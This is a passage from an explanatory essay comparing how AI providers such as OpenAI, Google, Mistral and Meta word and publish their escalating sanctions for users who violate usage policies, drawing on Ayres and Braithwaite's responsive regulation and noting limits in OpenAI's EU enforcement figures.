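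Google and Mistral use broader wording. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies*, a page from an archive of companies' terms, quotes Mistral's warning that violations may lead to temporary suspension, permanent termination or a report to the authorities. It also quotes a Google clause that lets the company suspend or end access to its generative AI services and that mentions severe or repeated violations separately. Under such clauses, a company can follow almost any policy, but it makes no binding promise to start with a mild response.

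OpenAI's 2024 description does not give the number of violations that leads to an account closure. Ayres and Braithwaite would want the steps to be visible, because people can respond only to a threat they know about. But the two also thought that uncertainty about the next sanction helps a regulator bluff. Meta's published threshold of seven violations is fairer to ordinary users but helps a patient adversary. A provider could publish the steps but not the exact numbers.

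It is also hard to check how often providers follow their own steps. In its EU figures for 2025, OpenAI puts warnings and suspensions in one category, so a reader can't tell from that category how many people it only warned.
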